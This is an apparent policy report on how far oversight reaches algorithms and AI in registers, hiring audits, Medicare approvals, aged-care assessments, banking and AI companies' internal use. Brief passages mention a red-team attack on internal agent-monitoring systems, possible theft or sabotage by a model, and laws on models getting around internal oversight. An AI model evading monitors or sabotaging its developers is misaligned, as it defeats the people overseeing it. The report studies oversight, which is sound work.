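Before the standard came out, the government commissioned research on what people wanted from it. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes several weeks of online discussions with 36 people, 32 of whom finished. Participants thought all the information should be public, but expected to look at it only if they had a problem. They also expected journalists and researchers to examine it and raise any concerns. The group was too small to represent the country, though participants knew as little about public sector algorithms as people in the larger awareness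 surveys.

A person with a problem will search the register only if she suspects that software was involved. Participants in the research suggested telling people directly, for instance in a letter, that an algorithm is in use, why, and whom to ask about it. If a benefits letter included a link to the relevant record, a claimant could find it when she needed it.

In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records increased public understanding and trust. Trust is a poor measure of scrutiny, because a well-written record can reassure readers even if the tool it describes is faulty. The number of audits, complaints and corrections that the records led to would be a better measure.

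### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require such an audit. Employers must also notify applicants and let them request another method of assessment. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

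For software that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor compares groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity using

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group selected}}{\text{share of the most-selected group selected}}$$

If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The employer has to publish that figure, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to change the software. Older discrimination laws still apply.

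In "Null Compliance" (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others could argue that theirs fell outside the definition, which covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering software if, for example, an employer relies on its score alone or gives the score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets the definition, and if they decide it doesn't, they don't have to publish anything.

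The rate of compliance is therefore unknown. If only 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, 90% of those had published an audit, but if 300 did, only 6% had. The published audits may also be more favourable than a full set would be. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer with poor results has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

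New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from DiNapoli's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Inspectors are most needed in these cases because outsiders have no published information to examine.

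RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city had missed; the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit also criticised how the city handled complaints, how rarely it looked for violations itself and how poorly it reviewed bias audits. The city agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

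New York's list of its own software has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) covers a later audit by DiNapoli's office and notes that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully, using more software, or both.

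### Who can use published information

The best argument for registers is that they help people who already look for faults, such as journalists, lawyers and auditors. Without a register, these people have to discover that a system exists and then request documents about it. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), a review of research on algorithmic transparency, found that such requests often fail. In one US study, only 21 of 73 requests that mentioned an algorithm or source code produced either. In another, researchers sent 42 requests about six prediction programs, and only one program's operators supplied both the algorithm and substantial details of its development. Brazilian researchers asked 30 cities about facial recognition on public transport. Fourteen said they used it, and six of those answered all the questions.

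A register that lists a program's name, supplier and data sources would let a lawyer ask for specific contracts and test results, and the agency could no longer deny that the program exists. Agencies might still refuse some requests because they claim trade secrecy or don't have the supplier's documents.

Auditors can use a register to choose systems at random. If 27 of the 136 tools in Tesseract's collection had serious faults, an auditor who examined ten at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 27. She would also need to search purchasing records for unregistered tools.

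Outside researchers already monitor some disclosures. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, a study described in ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) found many of them hard to find or uninformative. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* records changes to that department's statement, which grew by more than 5,700 characters in August 2026. Anyone can use the tracker to see what an agency has added or removed. The study, the tracker and Tesseract's collection don't test the software itself, so someone still has to follow up.

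There is no proof that registers lead to corrections. Neither the Canadian register study nor the UK government's progress reports describe an entry that caused an agency to correct a system. Neither source was written to answer this question, so such cases may well exist.

A British case shows how a published inspection can help correct an automated system. The Home Office used software that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green groups, partly by nationality. In 2017 the independent inspector of borders warned in a published report that the tool could end up making decisions in practice. The report gave the tool's critics evidence, but the Home Office kept using the tool until August 2020, when it agreed to stop in response to a lawsuit by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove.

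### Can publication replace inspection?

Some critics think registers could make oversight worse. Das and colleagues warn that completing a register can become a compliance exercise that makes an agency appear accountable although nobody can challenge its decisions. Ministers can point to the register when asked what they are doing about faulty software. The public assumes that journalists will read the entries, and journalists may assume that a regulator has checked them. Publication would then encourage the same complacency that several layers of human review can produce inside an organisation.

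No study has shown that governments inspect less after they create a register. The Netherlands has a public register, and its Court of Audit has also examined algorithms directly. New York City's enforcement was weak, but it might have been just as weak under a law that required audits and kept them private. Registers cost little compared with inspections, so a government could easily afford both. The danger is greatest where a legislature treats publication as the main safeguard and gives no one the staff or legal powers to check what organisations publish.

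Valderrama and colleagues stress that transparency is a means to accountability but cannot guarantee it. What an organisation publishes also matters. The US workplace safety agency's effective press releases reported what inspectors had found, whereas most register entries contain only an agency's own description of its software. Governments could make registers more useful by adding the date and findings of each system's last independent inspection. Auditors could then start with high-risk systems that nobody has inspected.

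## How much oversight should we expect for AI in back-office work?

A register can show that a government uses a program, but outsiders had to sue to learn how one new Medicare system was performing. Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people and some disabled people, began a pilot called WISeR in January 2026. Private companies in the pilot use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the government for records in March. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages it obtained, including contracts, status reports and complaints from doctors and hospitals.

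### Medicare approvals

Many US insurers require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. Private Medicare plans already use AI for this, and patient groups have complained that some decisions came from software alone, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, used to require prior authorisation for only a short list of services. The WISeR model added more than a dozen procedures to that list in six states.

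A human clinician must review every refusal. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, explains that AI companies earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, and lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. Losing the payment is a weak deterrent if few patients appeal. For example, if a company earns $200 per refusal and 10% of wrongly refused patients appeal and win, it still averages $180 per wrongful refusal. The government can also cut the pay of companies that score poorly on quality. This penalty would work better if the score came from rechecking a random sample of refusals.

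The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, noticed problems within weeks. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters to patients or doctors. In Washington state, CMS questioned a pattern of refusals after several complaints from health care providers. The companies' published replies mostly described the difficulties of a rushed start.

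CMS had a contract with each company and could withhold payment, so it could act before the public knew much about these problems. But its letters mostly concern delays and missing paperwork, and don't show how many patients went without needed treatment.

The dispute then became public. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* (Office of Senator Cantwell) presents a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that once took about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the pilot, but the doctors and patients quoted in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) had similar complaints. In June, a Republican-led House committee voted to cut off WISeR's funding. In July, the Senate defeated an attempt to end the pilot, with the parties on opposite sides (Olsen, 2026,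 *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The law that currently funds the pilot expires on 11 December 2026.

### Care assessments and benefit payments

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool sets older people's funding and their priority for help at home. The assessors who record their answers lost the power to override the tool on 1 November 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Older people learn the result without getting a full explanation of how the tool reached it.

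SBS News reports that 989 people had asked for a review by March 2026, compared with 178 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. Of the 606 completed reviews, 132 (22%) found that the person needed a new assessment. That rate can't be applied to all assessments, because people with a wrong result are more likely to ask for a review. The health department completed over 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If it has kept a similar pace, only about one person in a hundred has requested a review.

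In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments, and Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In October, the Ombudsman concluded that the department had run the system unreasonably and had not followed two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and one on having a body to audit them (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The department cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions, but these involved earlier versions. Officials told the Senate that they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm (Rintoul, *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*).

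The Ombudsman's investigation was the most thorough by an outside body, and it came almost a year after assessors lost their power to override the tool. It did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, so it contained no estimate of how often the tool is wrong. Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, lists the assessment system only as a possible subject for an audit.

Benefits agencies use software to stop payments as well as to calculate them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* examines software that cancelled Australian job seekers' income support. The software had not been updated to reflect a change in the law. The job seekers knew their payments had stopped, but to find the fault they would have had to compare the program with the amended law. In November 2024, staff at the employment department told the Ombudsman that some cancellations might be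 unlawful. Agencies are also adopting newer AI for less visible work. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions has used it to sort claimants' letters so that staff see the most urgent ones first, which affects how long everyone else waits.

### Bank compliance checks

Banks have used software for decades to look for signs of money laundering. It compares payments with a customer's usual activity, checks names against sanctions lists, and sends alerts to an analyst, who decides whether to investigate further or report the customer to the authorities. Some banks now use language models to collect the documents for each alert and draft the analyst's conclusion.

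Banks often give customers no useful reason for blocking a payment or closing an account. US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported them to the authorities, and UK law often does too. But regulators can examine the bank's rules, alerts and case files, and US banks must also arrange independent tests of their anti-money-laundering programmes.

### AI companies' use of their own models

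AI companies use their most capable models for research, sometimes before releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic disclosed that its staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development. Models used this way help decide what code to change, what training data to create and whether another model has passed a test. Nobody outside the company is told about these decisions, although an error could carry over into a model that millions of people use.

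*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of the user reports, outside research and news coverage that a public release does. Companies often give their staff versions of a model that comply with any request. They can also let an internal model read private code or start training runs, which a public chatbot cannot do.

Outsiders can inspect this work if a company lets them. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues use this example to argue that outside access improves safety. The example is good evidence that such inspections can find faults, though a company that volunteers for one may be more careful than a company that doesn't.

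### How these systems differ from older scoring software

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government systems into hand-coded rules, learned models that people can read, learned models that they can't, general-purpose models, and agents. It found that 41% of the influential papers it reviewed drew conclusions too broad for the kind of system studied. Predictions about back-office AI could also be too broad. Robodebt followed written rules, as does the aged-care tool, so their histories are an imperfect guide to oversight of general-purpose models and agents.

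One general-purpose model can serve many employers and agencies. Suppose ten agencies buy separate programs, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious fault. The chance that all ten programs are faulty is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If the agencies instead share one model with a 10% chance of a serious fault in the model itself, the chance that all ten are affected is 10%. The expected number of affected agencies is one in both cases, but sharing a model makes a failure at all ten much more likely. Sharing also makes inspection more efficient, since an inspector who finds the fault at one agency can warn the other nine. However, the supplier may update the model for everyone at once, so test results from March may not apply to the version in use in April.

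Agents take several steps before a human looks at the result. An AI agent handling a treatment request might read the medical file, look up the coverage rules, ask for a missing record and draft a refusal. If it takes eight steps, gets each one right 98% of the time and never corrects an earlier mistake, the share of files it handles without error is

$$0.98^8 \approx 85\%$$

Reviewers already tend to miss rare errors, and a reviewer who reads only an AI agent's draft letter may not notice that the agent misread a date in the second step. A complete log would help an inspector find the mistake, perhaps more easily than she could reconstruct a clerk's reasoning, but only if the organisation keeps the log and lets her see it.

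An insurer may use the model behind a famous chatbot to process claims without the public noticing. A claimant might use the chatbot to draft her appeal without knowing that the same model had helped to refuse her claim. Outsiders' tests of the chatbot are a poor guide to how the model handles claims, because the insurer gives it different instructions and documents.

### Five conditions for oversight

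The evidence from trading, aviation, credit and welfare suggests five conditions that make oversight more likely:

- The organisation tells the affected person about the decision and the software's part in it.
- Someone can trace the harm to the software.
- The people harmed are organised, or have organised allies.
- A regulator holds the data, or can get it without waiting for a complaint.
- A single dramatic failure is possible.

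Counting the conditions would be misleading because they lead to different kinds of oversight. Notice and tracing make complaints possible, and organisation helps them get heard. A regulator with data can inspect even if nobody complains. A dramatic failure can make legislators act, though they may respond with backlash instead of scrutiny.

The table gives rough judgements about each use.

| Use | Does the person know? | Can someone trace the harm? | Are those harmed organised? | Does a regulator have the data? | Is a dramatic failure possible? | Predicted oversight |
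|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare approvals | Usually of a refusal, less often of the AI | Often, with a doctor's help | Yes, through doctors and hospitals | Yes, CMS | Yes, a death after a refusal | Early contract checks, then a political fight that may end the pilot without measuring its errors |
| Bank compliance checks | Rarely | Examiners can, customers rarely can | Customers are not | Yes | Yes, a huge laundering scheme that the software missed | Routine inspection for missed crime, much less for wrongly blocked customers |
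| Care assessments | Of the result, not the reasoning | Partly, because assessors see odd results | Fairly well | The Ombudsman can ask, but nobody inspects routinely | Possible, but most harm is slow | Narrow corrections after complaints, with wider change only after a lawsuit or new law |
| Benefit processing | Often of the result, not the software | Rarely | Poorly | Auditors can ask, but seldom do | Unlikely | Late correction after a leak, news story or lawsuit |
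| AI companies' internal use | No | Rarely from outside | No | Mostly summaries that companies write | Yes, such as theft or sabotage by a model | Mainly company reports until a serious incident |

The conditions come from past cases, so using them to explain those cases does not test them. New cases could show that the conditions are wrong.

### Why banks and care assessments should differ

Regulators can examine banks' compliance checks on a schedule, without waiting for complaints. They have a strong reason to do so, because missing a large laundering scheme embarrasses the regulator as well as the bank whose software missed it. Complaints alone would lead to very little oversight, since customers rarely know what went wrong, and a person whose bank suspects her of a crime may not want to tell a reporter.

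Inspectors can still miss a great deal. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion after investigators found that its monitoring had left out 92% of its transaction volume for about six years. We therefore expect regulators to examine banks' use of newer AI, but not to find every fault.

Regulators will probably also examine some harms more carefully than others, as the UK's aviation regulator did with safety and delays. Bank examiners have clear legal duties concerning missed crime, while wrongly blocked customers are scattered and often don't know why they were blocked. A bank that adopts a model that flags more customers as suspicious might satisfy its examiner while harming more innocent people.

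No regulator routinely checks the results of care assessments, but people who notice problems have support. Assessors can see when a frail person has received a low classification, although they can't change it. Aged Care Guide reports that 21 federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. Robodebt's victims had no comparable support at first.

Robodebt also made later complaints easier to understand. A member of the government's own aged-care advisory panel compared the algorithm used in aged-care assessments to Robodebt. In November 2026 a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

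The government has so far offered less than that. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the tool should report in the first half of the year. The Ombudsman recommended that officials be able to replace any clinically inappropriate result, but the department only noted the recommendation. A general power to override results could raise spending, which gives the government a reason to resist it, just as expected savings gave it a reason to resist with Robodebt. An opposition bill would create that power and require decision notices to explain how officials had used the tool.

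In the aged-care case, complaints and political pressure have already produced changes without a court ruling. This is partial evidence against the conclusion Robodebt would suggest, that only a lawsuit can force a broad correction. Litigation is more likely to be necessary where the people assessed have fewer allies.

### Predictions that could fail

The probabilities below are rough judgements, but each prediction has a date and a result that would count against it.

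- **Bank compliance checks (65%).** By the end of 2028, a banking regulator in the US, the UK or the EU will publish specific faults that it found by examining banks' use of general-purpose models or agents for compliance. It will do so before any such fault causes a national scandal. The prediction fails if the scandal comes first or no regulator publishes such findings.
- **Medicare approvals (55%).** By the end of 2027, Congress or CMS will have ended WISeR or stopped paying companies a share of the savings. Nobody will first have published an error rate based on a random sample of refusals.
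- **Care assessments (65%).** At the end of 2027, Australian assessors will still have no general power to replace the tool's results. If they gain one without a lawsuit, Robodebt will have been a poor guide.
- **Benefit processing (75%).** Suppose that by the end of 2028 a serious fault in a benefits agency's use of a general-purpose model becomes national news in the US, the UK, Australia or the Netherlands. The first such fault will have come to light through a claimant, lawyer, journalist or member of staff, not a scheduled inspection.
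- **AI companies' internal use (80%).** By the end of 2028, no US state will have penalised an AI company over internal use of a model unless the problem had already become public in some other way.

The bank and benefits predictions are the most useful pair to compare. Both uses of AI are largely hidden from the people they affect, but only banks have regulators who routinely examine their files. If scheduled inspections reveal faults in benefits software as often as in bank software, the regulator's access to data matters less than the table implies. If bank faults also come to light mainly through leaks and scandals, the table overstates how well routine inspection works.

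### Could concern about chatbots spread to hidden systems?

These predictions may underestimate public attention. People who worry about chatbots may start asking where else organisations use AI, and a legislator who has studied chatbots for one bill will find the next bill easier to write. The Senate voted on WISeR less than seven months after it began, although patients never deal with its software directly. Michigan's MiDAS, by comparison, ran for about 18 months before it attracted wide coverage.

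It is hard to tell how much the AI mattered. Patients and doctors disliked prior authorisation long before companies used AI for it. WISeR also delayed treatment and paid companies more when Medicare paid for less, either of which could have caused a dispute even if human clerks had made the decisions. The Government Accountability Office raised two objections in May 2026 that would apply even if the companies used no AI. It objected to the transfer of "decision-making authority" to private companies and to CMS's failure to submit the plan to Congress.

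Concern can also spread only to systems that people can identify. Doctors know which treatments need approval under WISeR, so they can connect a delay to it. A bank customer whose payment is blocked may be very worried about AI in general without knowing that it affected her. Spillover should therefore help most where organised groups, such as doctors, can already see the system being used, and least in bank checks and benefit processing.

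### What the frontier-model laws require

New laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are stronger evidence against the predictions because they cover some internal use whether or not anyone complains. The table compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
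| Reports on risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

California requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models that a company uses extensively internally, even if it never releases them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The company must also address the risk that a model will get around its internal oversight.

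The developer must then send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing (Mayer Brown, 2025). These summaries are confidential (Cal OES). Members of the public can also report serious incidents. The statute requires the report form to ask whether the incident involved internal use (CounselStack), though only employees are likely to know.

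Kwon and Casper criticize the California and New York laws for not defining "extensively", which gives companies some freedom to decide when the duties begin. They also note that the states receive summaries rather than the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to describe how they use a model, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither California's law nor the EU code specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose.

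Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits. Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general (Cooley, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) says the audit rules start a year after the rest of the law, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives January 2028 as the start date for both the audits and the framework duty. It also says companies must review their risk assessments before extensive internal use.

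The audits could prove the prediction about AI companies wrong, especially if auditors test internal systems as Rein did. Auditors who only check whether a company followed its own framework may miss faults the framework doesn't cover. The first reports will show which kind of audit is being done, unless they are too heavily redacted.

These laws do little for people in the other four rows of the predictions table. They apply to companies that develop frontier models, not to every insurer, bank or agency that uses one, and the internal-use reports concern catastrophic risks. A model that wrongly refused thousands of insurance claims would probably not appear in those reports, even if its developer filed every one on time.
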